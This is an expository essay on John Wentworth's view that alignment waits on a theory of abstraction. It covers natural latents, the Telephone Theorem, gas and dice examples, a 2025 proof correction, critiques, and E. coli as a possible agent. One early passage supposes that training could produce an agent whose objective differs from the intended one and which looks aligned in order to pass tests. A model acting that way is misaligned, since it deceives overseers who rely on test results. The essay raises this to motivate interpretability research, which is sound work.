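# Abstraction as a bottleneck in alignment: finding agents, world models and high-level objects

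## The claim that several alignment problems wait on a theory of abstraction

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Its questions concern agents, goals, human values, and the ordinary objects that people care about, such as trees. These are high-level things, not basic ingredients of physics or of the arithmetic inside a computer. Each is an abstraction, a summary of part of a system that keeps the information relevant outside that part and drops the rest. For example, a weather map gives one air pressure for a whole district and omits the positions of the molecules, which would hardly improve the forecast.

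In his 2021 essay *The Plan*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that many alignment problems are stuck because researchers lack a theory of abstraction. Such a theory would give a general account of which summaries a system admits, which of them different minds will share, and how to detect them. Wentworth has restated the claim several times, and in *The Plan − 2025 Update* he still calls natural abstraction, his name for the abstractions that many different minds would arrive at, "the most robust bottleneck" where plans get stuck.

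### Looking inside a neural network

Several of the problems he has in mind concern neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. A neural network is a calculation done in layers. An input such as an image or a sentence enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to each sum, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit that produces one of these numbers is called a neuron, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the final output scores well on a set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

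Engineers choose a network's architecture and training objective, but they don't write the program that training produces, so a network can do its job well without anyone knowing how. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) warns that any search over a space rich enough to contain agents might find one whose objective differs from that of the search. Such an agent would have an incentive to look aligned. Because it could produce the same good test results as a harmless network, many alignment researchers want to examine the activations and weights themselves. This is the work of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the representations and computations inside it.

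### The five questions

Wentworth lists five questions that he thinks a theory of abstraction would unblock. In paraphrase:

1. What is the right way to carve out a subsystem, a part of a larger system that one treats as a single thing? The part might be an agent (a system whose behaviour is explained by what it is trying to bring about), an optimiser (a process that steers towards states that score well on some criterion) or a world model (internal structure that stands for the state of the environment and serves to predict it). He wants an answer reliable enough to let someone say with confidence that "there are no agents embedded in this trained neural net".
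2. What kinds of thing show up in world models? An AI might have internal notions of a tree, a rock or a car, and these might match the human notions closely or loosely.
3. How can people measure high-level things like trees or agents in the real world, in ways that keep working in new settings?
4. Humans care about trees and cars, and not about quantum fields. How can one put that into mathematics?
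5. How can people translate the concepts inside a trained system into concepts they understand, without missing anything important, or at least while being able to tell when they have missed something?

A person who plants a tree illustrates the fourth problem. Her preferences concern the tree in her world model, but she wants the actual tree to be healthy, not merely to believe that it is. Stating this requires some general way to connect the tree in her model with the one in the garden.

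Wentworth's main reason for thinking abstraction matters so much is that nobody has a robust, general and readable way to measure high-level abstractions. He pictures success as a "thermometer of abstraction" that someone could point at a simulation or a trained network to find out, in standard units, whether it has a concept of a tree.

### What makes a bottleneck robust

A bottleneck is a subproblem that people must solve before they can get further. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), Wentworth calls a bottleneck robust when it blocks many different plans. His example is an engineer in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier out of solid material, before anyone knows how. Any particular plan will probably fail, so the engineer does better to work on subproblems that many plans share, such as making prototypes quickly and finding ways to see the electric fields inside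 them. A subproblem that blocks every plan the engineer can think of is also more likely to block plans nobody has thought of yet, including the one people eventually use.

In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth tries to show that abstraction is a bottleneck by following three different routes. The first is to use interpretability to read off a system's internal concepts, find a good goal among them, and edit the system so that it steers towards that goal. This requires knowing which internal structures represent concepts. The second is to understand agents made of the same stuff as their surroundings. Defining a self-copying bacterium in terms of low-level physics requires first saying what makes one thing a copy of another, which Wentworth guesses is about 80% of the difficulty. The third is for people who think that humans must get better at philosophy before they can tell an AI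 what they want. He reckons that 60–80% of philosophy consists of finding exact definitions for intuitive concepts, which is also work on abstraction. The percentages are guesses, but the three routes do run into similar-looking problems.

He also has some evidence from his own change of mind. By October 2022 he had come to think that corrigibility, roughly an AI's openness to correction, was probably a better target than human values, yet his research agenda stayed mostly the same. He adds that two other researchers, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had moved towards the same cluster of problems within about a year. Their convergence is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three belong to one small community and discuss each other's work. He also doesn't find abstraction to be a bottleneck for every approach. He sets aside further training on human ratings, and several other popular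 approaches, because he expects them to fail for other reasons, so his claim that the bottleneck is "robust" depends on his being right to dismiss them.

### A die of unknown bias

Probability theory has a fairly exact definition of what makes one variable the right summary, which can be illustrated with dice. Imagine a bag that holds equal numbers of two sorts of die. One sort lands on 6 half the time and on each of the other faces a tenth of the time. The other sort favours 1 in the same way. Someone draws a die and rolls it repeatedly in front of an onlooker, who sees the rolls but not which sort of die it is. The sort, or bias, is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains the observations.

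Before the first roll, the onlooker should give a six a 30% chance. If the first roll is a six, the chance that the second is also a six rises to about 43%, because the first roll is evidence that the die favours sixes. If somebody tells the onlooker that the die favours sixes, the chance of a six is 50% on every roll, whatever came before. The rolls are conditionally independent, which means that they are independent given the bias.

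Entropy puts numbers on uncertainty. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit and a roll of a fair six-sided die 2.585 bits, as Sayir (2014), in *3F1 Information Theory Course*, works out. The sort of die in the bag is as uncertain as a coin flip, so it too has 1 bit. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from learning another, and Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, note that a value of zero means the two are independent.

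Two single rolls of the die from the bag have a mutual information of only about 0.05 bits. Two runs of 500 rolls have almost exactly 1 bit, because either run alone is enough to identify the sort of die, and the die's bias is all that the runs have in common. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use a die of unknown bias, with 1,000 rolls split into two halves, as an example of what they call a natural latent, a variable that accounts for everything the parts share and that an observer can work out from each part separately.

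The same reasoning applies to real dice, which are biased to varying degrees. In the nineteenth century, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times. The white die showed 3,246 ones and 3,932 sixes, where a fair die would average 3,333 of each. In *Wolf's Dice*, Wentworth calculates that the white die's counts are around $10^{50}$ times more probable if the die has some unknown bias than if it is fair.

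Summaries are rarely exact, and entropy also measures how far off they are. In another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. The two majorities nearly always agree. A person who has seen the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the first majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

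### The argument in three premises

Wentworth doesn't set his argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Each of the five questions asks which variables or boundaries are the right ones for describing a system.
2. When people choose these by hand, the choice fails outside the conditions they had in mind.
3. With a theory of abstraction, people could work out the right ones from the system itself.

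Therefore the five questions wait on a theory of abstraction.

The first premise fits the questions about subsystems, world models and translation well, but is a weaker fit for the question about caring. The gardener may have exactly the right variable in her head and still need a way to connect it to the actual tree.

Wentworth's slogan for the second premise is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". An ontology is the set of variables and kinds of thing a model uses to describe the world. His main evidence comes from interpretability. Early researchers took single neurons as the units of meaning and found some that responded to recognisable visual concepts. But a single neuron often encodes several unrelated concepts, a problem the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists among the field's main challenges. Others then turned to sparse autoencoders, which re-express the activations as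 combinations of a few features at a time, or to the geometry of activity across many neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes these as different choices about what to explain. Wentworth thinks that in each case somebody picked a structure that was easy to measure and then treated it as the natural unit.

People outside his programme agree with much of this. According to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), even "unsupervised" methods make assumptions about which components to study, and the analysis will fail if it assumes the wrong basic units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports broad agreement that how to break networks into the correct units "remains a central problem". This shows that the popular ways of choosing units by hand have had trouble, but not that every such choice must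 fail.

The third premise depends on right answers existing, and Wentworth points to mutual information as a reason to think they do. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking its secrets by radio, and they make sure the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. Correlation only measures linear relations, so a clever eavesdropper can still exploit other kinds. For example, if a signal takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, its square has zero correlation with it but shares about 0.92 bits of information with it. If the engineers instead bring the mutual information to zero, the eavesdropper can learn nothing about the internal signals from the leak, however clever he is.

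The history of entropy suggests how a definition can become this sturdy. As Sayir recounts, Claude Shannon wanted a measure of information that varies continuously with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and adds up across independent sources. He proved that only the logarithmic formula meets all three conditions. Shannon still had to choose the conditions, but they are much easier to defend than a formula picked for convenience. Wentworth hopes for a similar theorem about concepts, though nobody has one yet. It would identify which structures in a trained network correspond to which structures in the environment, so interpretability researchers would know where to look.

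### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a theory of abstraction would probably help. The claim that the questions *wait* on such a theory also requires that nothing else would do, which isn't obvious. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* offers a candidate for the right units in many networks: combinations of a vector for an item with a vector for the role it plays. Its case for these units rests on their causal influence on the models' behaviour, without a general theory of abstraction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* does call for firmer theory, but about why neural networks generalise from their training examples, which may or may not be the same subject.

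It helps to ask, for each question separately, whether the theory is necessary, sufficient or merely helpful. The theory is *necessary* if nobody can answer the question to the required standard without it. A single reliable method that doesn't use the theory would refute this. It is *sufficient* if only routine engineering remains once people have it. An obstacle that the theory leaves in place would refute this. For example, a lab might locate an AI's concept of a tree perfectly and still have no way to make the AI look after trees. The theory is *merely helpful* if it would make the work faster or more dependable but there are other ways to do it.

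By calling abstraction a bottleneck, Wentworth implies that understanding it is necessary, and in *The Plan* he describes that understanding as "a necessary component" of the answers he wants about agency. He doesn't claim that it is sufficient for alignment. In the 2023 version, corrigibility is among the problems still to solve after the theorem he hopes for, and he names parts of that problem that others could work on without waiting for the theorem.

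Much then depends on what a researcher has to show. A rough method that works on one network may be enough to show that it contains an optimiser, because the researcher only has to find one. Wentworth asks for a way to show that a network contains no agents, which requires a method that would have caught any agent, including kinds nobody has seen before. His question about translation is similar, because answering it requires people to know what they have missed. Finding an optimiser can refute the claim that nothing is possible without a theory of abstraction, but it leaves open whether these harder tasks need one.

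## What a theory of abstraction says about a gas in a box

Wentworth often explains abstraction with a gas in a sealed, insulated box, which is probably the example his mathematics fits best. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, yet physicists can predict most of what it will do from a few numbers such as its temperature and volume. A theory of abstraction should explain why these are the right numbers.

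Suppose an observer knows the position and velocity of every molecule, with only tiny errors. Molecules are roughly round, so when two of them collide, a small error about where they touch becomes a larger error about the directions in which they fly apart, and the next collision enlarges it again. If each collision multiplied the error by ten, an error in the twentieth decimal place would reach the first after nineteen collisions, and a molecule in ordinary air has billions of collisions every second. Physicists call this rapid growth of small differences chaos.

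Collisions pass energy from one molecule to another without changing the total, and the number of molecules and the volume of the box also stay the same. According to the 2025 update to *The Plan*, these conserved quantities soon summarise everything an observer can use to predict the gas. The best forecast of the molecules' speeds is then the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard formula for how speeds vary among molecules at a given temperature. Even a superintelligence could not make a better forecast, because its measurements would also contain some error.

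This argument depends on the measurement error. In classical physics, the exact positions and velocities at one moment determine those at every other moment, so collisions preserve all the information but push it into decimal places that nobody can measure. Wentworth adds that chaos also amplifies quantum uncertainty, in which case even perfect instruments wouldn't help for long.

### Information at a distance

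In 2021, Wentworth generalised the argument in *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is a single yes or no, and each player reverses the answer they heard 10% of the time. What the first listener hears shares 0.53 bits of information with the original message, but by the tenth listener this has fallen to 0.008 bits. If the players instead garble the words of a longer message but always keep the number of words the same, the message's length survives however long the line is. Wentworth concludes that any information the later players don't pass on almost perfectly will disappear if the line is long enough.

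For a gas, the messages are snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments. For a hot toaster and a thermometer on the other side of the kitchen, they are the layers of air in between. Call the messages $M_0, M_1, M_2, \dots$, where each one depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Passing a message on can't add information about where it started, so

$$I(M_0;M_1) \ge I(M_0;M_2) \ge I(M_0;M_3) \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

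where $I$ is mutual information. A quantity that never rises and can't fall below zero must level off. Once it has, $M_{n+1}$ contains just as much information about $M_0$ as $M_n$ does. By the Telephone Theorem, this can happen only if there are functions $f_n$ and $f_{n+1}$ such that

$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) \quad \text{with probability 1,}$$

and $f_n(M_n)$ contains everything that $M_n$ can reveal about $M_0$. Wentworth calls this equation a deterministic constraint. In the gas, the functions work out the energy, the number of molecules and the volume from a snapshot, and the constraint is that these stay the same.

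To prove this, let $f_n(M_n)$ be the list of probabilities that someone who has seen $M_n$ gives to the possible values of $M_0$. Seeing $M_{n+1}$ as well wouldn't change this list, because $M_{n+1}$ comes entirely from $M_n$ and some unrelated noise. And if no information disappeared between the two messages, someone who has seen $M_{n+1}$ wouldn't change their list on seeing $M_n$. Both people would have the same list after seeing both messages, so their lists must have been the same before.

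A reader's comment under the essay calls this mathematics "pretty tautological", which is partly fair. The function in the proof is the best possible forecast of $M_0$. The theorem guarantees that these forecasts eventually stop getting worse, but it doesn't show that energy is the quantity to measure. The comment also points out that the proof assumes the information levels off exactly, when it may instead keep approaching a limit without reaching it.

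Wentworth illustrates this creeping with string. Someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one, throws the old one away, and keeps doing the same with each new piece. Every cut is off by a random amount, typically a millimetre, so no exact constraint links one generation to the next. But the number of pieces doubles each time, so the errors increasingly cancel out in the average. After any number of generations, the average length is still within about a millimetre of the original. Wentworth suspects, but has no proof, that every constraint which holds only in the limit involves some kind of average. The temperature of a gas is an average over a vast number of molecules.

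### Mediation and redundancy

The Telephone Theorem identifies what survives along one line of messages. To work out when different observers will have matching summaries, Wentworth and Lorell use natural latents. Take two small chunks of a gas that has settled down, some distance apart. Write $X_1$ and $X_2$ for the exact states of their molecules, and $\Lambda$ for a latent variable such as the temperature. A natural latent has to meet two conditions:

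- **Mediation:** once someone knows $\Lambda$, learning about one chunk tells them nothing more about the other. In symbols, $P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$.
- **Redundancy:** someone can work out $\Lambda$ from either chunk alone. In symbols, $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

Temperature nearly meets both conditions. Each chunk is large enough to give a good estimate of it, and because of chaos the two sets of molecules have almost nothing else in common.

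Both conditions have approximate versions, whose errors are measured in bits. The mediation error is the mutual information that the chunks still share once $\Lambda$ is known, $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing one chunk, $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ or $H(\Lambda\mid X_2)$. If all the errors are zero, the natural latent is exact.

An exact natural latent is easy to construct. Suppose somebody flips a fair coin and tells Alice and Bob the result, and each of them then flips another coin in private. Each now has a record of two bits, and only the first flip is common to both. That shared flip is a natural latent because it can be read off either record, and for anyone who knows it, Alice's record gives no further information about Bob's.

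Now suppose instead that Alice and Bob each have one fair bit, and that their bits agree 90% of the time. This pair has no exact natural latent. Redundancy would require a function of Alice's bit that always equals some function of Bob's. Since every combination of the two bits sometimes occurs, the functions would have to give the same answer every time. A latent that never varies can't explain why the bits usually agree, so mediation fails. The best anyone can do is to trade one error against the other:

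| Choice of latent | Mediation error | Largest redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Alice's bit, or Bob's | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| A hidden third bit, which each copies correctly 94.7% of the time | 0 | 0.30 bits |

Larger parts make the problem easier. Suppose Alice and Bob each have eleven noisy copies of the hidden bit instead of one. A majority vote among the eleven almost always recovers the bit, and the redundancy error drops below 0.001 bits. The large number of molecules in each chunk of gas helps in the same way.

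Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when the two parts obey a deterministic constraint and are independent once its value is known. The shared coin flip meets this requirement. Most interesting cases meet it only roughly, so the theory's usefulness depends on how well its theorems hold under approximation.

### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem is that, for any two latents $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda'$ over the same parts, if $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

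To see why, suppose we know $\Lambda$, which makes the two parts independent. Since $\Lambda'$ can be worked out from either part, the value worked out from one part must be independent of the value worked out from the other. But these two values are always the same, so $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself. This is possible only if $\Lambda'$ has a single possible value once $\Lambda$ is known.

With errors, the result becomes

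$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2,$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the mediation error of $\Lambda$, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the redundancy errors of $\Lambda'$ for the two parts. Small errors in the conditions can therefore cause only a small error in the conclusion.

Wentworth and Lorell test this on two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The first batch's majority satisfies redundancy approximately, with an error of zero for the first batch and 0.058 bits for the second. The second figure is plausible because the majority is uncertain only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. If every bias is equally likely, that happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit.

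With the larger redundancy error for both batches, the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Keeping the two errors separate lowers the limit to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.041 bits, so the guarantee is reasonably tight in this case.

The theorem implies that a natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, because every other mediator contains it. It is also the largest possible redundant variable, because it contains every other redundant variable. If two people each find a natural latent over the same parts, each person's latent determines the other's. They might use different units, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit, but their latents would hold the same information.

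### Translating between two observers

Wentworth wants a theory that covers minds that think in very different ways. In the example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice and Bob predict a series of numbers. Alice treats them as rolls of a biased die, while Bob uses a large neural network. Their predictions agree, but Bob's network contains nothing labelled "bias".

Alice can nevertheless show that parts of Bob's network must encode the bias. For her, the bias is a natural latent between the first 100 numbers and the next 100. If a researcher finds activations in the network that mediate between the same two batches, the central theorem implies that those activations determine the bias, though they may also contain much more information. If the researcher finds activations that can be predicted from either batch alone, the bias determines those activations.

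Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses, hers must be a natural latent. Bob could use the whole first batch as his latent, since it trivially accounts for everything the two batches share. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of the first batch alone. Bob could also use the whole second batch, so her latent must be a function of each batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

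The guarantee is impressive because it assumes nothing about how Bob's mind works. But it makes several other assumptions, and each of them leaves out cases that matter for alignment:

- **Alice and Bob agree about the observables.** They must give the same probabilities to everything that could happen in the two parts, although they can disagree about the rest of the world. This excludes an AI that predicts those parts better than people do.
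- **They divide the world in the same way.** Both must treat the same things as $X_1$ and $X_2$. If choosing the right boundaries is itself the problem, as it is when someone wants to find an agent inside a larger system, the theorem takes for granted part of what it would need to explain.
- **Bob's latent satisfies mediation.** This excludes a Bob who gets the right answers from an enormous lookup table and has no internal variable that accounts for what the parts share.
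- **A natural latent exists.** For the two bits that agree 90% of the time, Alice has nothing to translate exactly.

The theorem establishes only that a translation exists. It doesn't provide a way to find the right activations in Bob's network or to read the bias off them.

The agreement about observables is especially delicate, because Alice and Bob can almost agree by a standard measure and still disagree completely about what there is to translate. Wentworth and Lorell themselves published a counterexample, which is roughly this. Alice thinks that a channel transmits a million random bits perfectly, apart from a one in $2^{50}$ chance that it outputs pure noise. Bob is sure that it outputs pure noise. For Alice, the whole million-bit message is a natural latent between the two ends of the channel, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the two ends share nothing, so his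 natural latent is empty. Yet the standard measure of their disagreement is small. If Bob is right, using Alice's probabilities instead of his adds at most 50 bits to a description of what happens, which is tiny beside a million.

### A correction in October 2025

Taken literally, the coin's bias fails the redundancy condition completely, because it can be any number between 0 and 1 and no finite batch of flips is enough to determine all of its infinitely many decimal places. Rounding the bias helps, but the two batches then still share some information about the dropped digits.

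Wentworth and Lorell sometimes use a weaker condition, which requires only that one part gives almost as much information about the latent as all the parts together. Latents that meet this condition are called stochastic natural latents, while those that each part determines are called deterministic. Under the weaker condition, the bias has an error of about half a bit for two batches of 1,000 flips, compared with the 3.9 bits or so that the batches share. Longer batches don't reduce this error, because doubling the number of flips always narrows down the bias by the same factor. The same arithmetic applies to the temperature of a gas estimated from two equal chunks, though Wentworth and Lorell give no error figure for the gas.

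The two researchers hoped to prove that any system with a stochastic natural latent also has a deterministic one that is nearly as good. Their first step was a theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, published around the end of August 2025. The theorem is about discarding a latent's value and drawing a new value at random, using only what one part of the system reveals about the latent. They claimed that the new latent would be almost as redundant as the old one, with a fixed limit on how much the error could grow.

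About six weeks later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the theorem was false. The proof had ignored a term that doesn't always become small, and they found a case in which the error grew more than tenfold and exceeded the limit. On 31 October, Lorell published a replacement in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, which proves that each error of the new latent is at most five times the sum of the old latent's errors.

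To get this result, he had to change how he measures error. The earlier work used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected number of extra bits needed to describe events using the wrong probabilities. The new result uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two and is therefore symmetrical and bounded. Lorell concedes that it looks "somewhat ad-hoc" and that he doesn't yet know which measure is right. This matters because the theory is supposed to determine such choices rather than leave them to convenience.

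The mistake doesn't affect the theorems about mediators and translation, because their proofs don't use resampling. But it suggests some caution about the parts of the theory that few people have checked. Gillen and Harwood found the error in only about six weeks, which is a sign that outsiders are reading the proofs closely.

### Computing abstractions in simulations

If abstractions belong to the system and not to the person describing it, a program should be able to find them. In 2021, Wentworth set out to write a program that would take a detailed simulation of a system and output its natural abstractions. The program should output something equivalent to energy when run on a simulated gas, without any hints from a person.

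Calculating directly how every part of the simulation affects every distant part is infeasible, because a list of the probabilities for just 100 on/off variables would need about $10^{30}$ entries. Wentworth had a working method for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and planned to extend it by treating small regions of more complicated systems as approximately linear. The plan failed because of chaos. Examining one small region may show how fast nearby paths separate there, but which information chaos erases depends on where those paths go afterwards, all the way around the system and back.

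The Telephone Theorem came out of this failure and made the task look easier. Instead of handling all the probabilities, a program could search for functions that keep the same value from one layer to the next, as a physicist looks for conserved quantities. Wentworth hoped to have efficient algorithms by mid-2022, but he reports that this "basically didn't happen".

Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade both tried to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. It is a good test because people readily see objects in it, such as the "gliders" that crawl across the grid. Both attempts failed. Wentworth also looked for abstractions, in a restricted, local sense, in a neural network that generates images, and he thought the method worked quite well there. He hadn't written up any of these experiments by the end of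 2022, so it is hard to judge that result.

Later work has tended towards general recipes. *Calculating natural latents via resampling*, for instance, describes a procedure that would take a probability distribution over the observables and return a natural latent. For a realistic gas, that distribution is hard to get in a usable form. Lorell's numerical checks of his replacement theorem used systems of three binary variables, whereas the gas has $10^{22}$ molecules. Physicists already knew which quantities to look for in the gas, and the theory explains their success after the fact. A program that found energy by itself, or gliders in the Game of Life, would be much stronger evidence for the theory.

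### What was still missing at the end of 2025

In the 2025 update, Wentworth and Lorell describe natural latents as a starting point and list several things the theory doesn't yet provide, even for the gas.

Natural latents may pick out energy, volume and the number of molecules as the variables that matter, but they don't supply the laws that govern the gas, such as the ideal gas law, which relates pressure to volume and temperature. The researchers want general rules for what such laws look like and an efficient way to derive them from the low-level physics.

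The theory also doesn't specify how a latent should be represented. Any recoding that keeps the same information counts as the same latent, so the energy of a gas is no more natural than its cube, or than its digits in reverse order. An engineer who wants to read a concept out of a neural network needs to know which form to look for. Wentworth and Lorell are particularly interested in why so many technical descriptions use boxes joined by lines, as in a circuit diagram. One reader suggests the reason is that people can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. A diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C would need a vast number of arrows, so nobody draws one, but a simulation of the molecules can produce the answer. If the reader is right, some of the structure that looks natural is natural only for minds with our limits.

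Another gap in the theory is how to get from the summary back to the details. Given the temperature of a gas, one would like to generate a realistic arrangement of the molecules in a small region. Those molecules also depend on the ones just outside the region, so one would first need a realistic arrangement of the outside ones, and the researchers don't know how to produce that in general.

Some systems don't fit the redundancy condition. In a tiny machine where every atom has a specific place, the position of one arm might be compatible with several things the machine could be doing, and you would need to see the whole arrangement to tell which. The machine's state still looks like a good abstraction. When a reader raised this example, Wentworth replied that he and Lorell were actively working on the problem, and that the natural way to relax the condition didn't work.

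All these gaps concern the physical system. Wentworth and Lorell say they understand even less about how a trained network comes to represent structure in the world.

### Natural for whom?

Harwood makes a more basic objection in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), arguing that two minds share an abstraction almost entirely because the minds are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't develop the concept of blue that a system with a colour camera may. Someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one. Defenders can restrict the claim that a "wide variety" of minds will converge to minds with similar senses, surroundings, memory limits and goals, but Harwood thinks it then amounts to little more than the claim that identical minds think alike.

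He illustrates the role of goals with a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The other wants a white border around a black centre. Both players see the whole grid and must use short programs. The first will probably find a concept of the top half useful, and the second a concept of the border.

Wentworth agrees that the surroundings must be similar, but he thinks different senses merely delay convergence, because capable minds build instruments, as people did to detect radio waves and ultraviolet light. He doesn't think the goals or the limits on memory need to be similar either, and he says that a failure to converge across different goals would count against his hypothesis. But the goals must be demanding enough to require general-purpose abilities, and moving a cursor around 36 squares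 is not. Weaker minds may each use a different subset of the same natural abstractions. A very powerful mind could do without them by simulating everything in detail, but this would take an enormous amount of computation.

Harwood's grid also has no chaos. Each square keeps its colour until a player changes it, so all 36 colours survive from one moment to the next, and the Telephone Theorem gives no reason to discard any of them. When nothing erases information, what a player should ignore depends mainly on the player's goals. The grid therefore shows how much the theory's account of a gas depends on chaos, but it doesn't refute that account.

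In a 2024 conversation with Wentworth, another researcher raised this point about the gas itself. Pressure is useful to people who care about tyres and weather. But it stays the same wherever any one molecule goes, so the researcher asked why an observer who cares only about where a particular molecule will be should have any use for it.

Wentworth answered that the observer can throw away more information than a physicist does, but can't usefully keep more. Chaos soon wipes out everything an ordinary measurement could reveal about the molecule's later position, beyond what follows from the pressure, temperature and volume. If those three quantities don't help with the observer's question, nothing else the observer has measured will.

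His opponent replied that this still depends on what the observer can measure. An observer with vastly better instruments could follow the molecule for longer and would find other summaries useful. Wentworth agreed that natural abstractions are in this sense relative to an observer. He added that capable observers keep extending what they can measure, so their abstractions should become more alike over time. His opponent found that reasonable but wanted a quantitative argument, which Wentworth didn't have.

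For a gas, the observer's precision makes very little difference. Since errors grow exponentially, an observer whose measurements are a million times more precise can predict only a few more collisions before the forecast fails. People, aliens and machines with any realistic instruments would all end up with the same few quantities. But this argument applies only to systems that erase detail this quickly, and many of the things people want an AI to understand don't. A tree keeps its shape for years, but so does a scratch on its bark, so chaos alone won't explain why a mind should have a concept for the tree and ignore the scratch.

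## Whether a bacterium is an agent, and where it ends

Like a tree, the bacterium *Escherichia coli* keeps its form as molecules enter and leave it. It is a single cell about two thousandths of a millimetre long, and biologists understand its machinery unusually well. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth points out that they describe it in two very different ways. They explain its behaviour by saying that the cell collects information, keeps a model of its surroundings and makes decisions. But their equations track changes in the amounts of various chemicals, and nothing in them obviously corresponds to a belief or a goal.

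*The Plan* asks whether E. coli is an agent and, if so, what its world model and goal are. Answering this also requires saying which molecules belong to the agent.

### How the cell finds food

When a grain of sugar dissolves in still water, the sugar is most concentrated near the grain and thins out with distance. E. coli climbs this gradient by alternating runs and tumbles. In a run, it swims roughly straight for about a second. In a tumble, it turns on the spot to face a random direction. If the concentration is rising, the next tumble tends to come later, so the cell travels further on runs towards the sugar.

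The timing depends on receptors in the cell's membrane. When food molecules bind to them, an enzyme called CheA becomes less active, which makes a tumble less likely. Other enzymes then slowly attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors until CheA returns to its usual activity. This adaptation takes about ten seconds. The tags record the recent concentration of food, and CheA responds to the difference between the recent and present concentrations.

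In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured how much information the cell gets this way. A swimming cell changes the concentration around it by moving, so its movements would be correlated with the concentration even if it ignored the food. To exclude this effect, the researchers held hundreds of cells still, changed the concentration of an attractive chemical by 10% at a time, and recorded CheA's activity. They then combined the results with recordings of freely swimming cells.

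In shallow gradients, where the concentration changes over millimetres or centimetres, CheA's activity carries only about 0.01 bits of information per second about how the concentration is changing. A cell would need one bit per run to be sure whether it was going up or down. With 0.01 bits about a yes-or-no question, the best guess is right about 56% of the time, but even this small advantage is useful over many runs. E. coli reached about 66% of the calculated maximum climbing speed for a cell that runs and tumbles with so little information.

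Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, then calculated how much a perfect observer could learn from the molecules that reach the receptors. In shallow gradients, this was about 100 times more information than CheA's activity contains, because noise inside the cell obscures most of it.

To judge from these results how well the cell reasons, we first have to decide where the decision-maker begins. If it begins at CheA, it makes good use of the information it receives, but if it begins at the outer surface, it wastes about 99% of what is available. In the second case, a rough calculation puts the cell at less than a tenth of the speed it could reach, because the maximum speed in a shallow gradient grows with the square root of the information.

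### Drawing the line with a Markov blanket

The membrane is the obvious boundary, and a concept from probability theory seems to justify it. A *Markov blanket* around part of a system is a set of variables that accounts for everything the inside and the outside have in common. If $z$ is the state of the inside, $s$ the state of the surroundings and $b$ the state of the blanket, then

$$p(s, z \mid b) = p(s \mid b)\,p(z \mid b).$$

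This has the same form as the mediation condition for a natural latent, except that the blanket consists of parts of the system itself. For E. coli, $z$ could be the chemistry inside the cell, $s$ the water around it, and $b$ the membrane and the rotating filaments that propel the cell. Food affects the inside only through the membrane, and the inside affects the water only through the membrane and the filaments.

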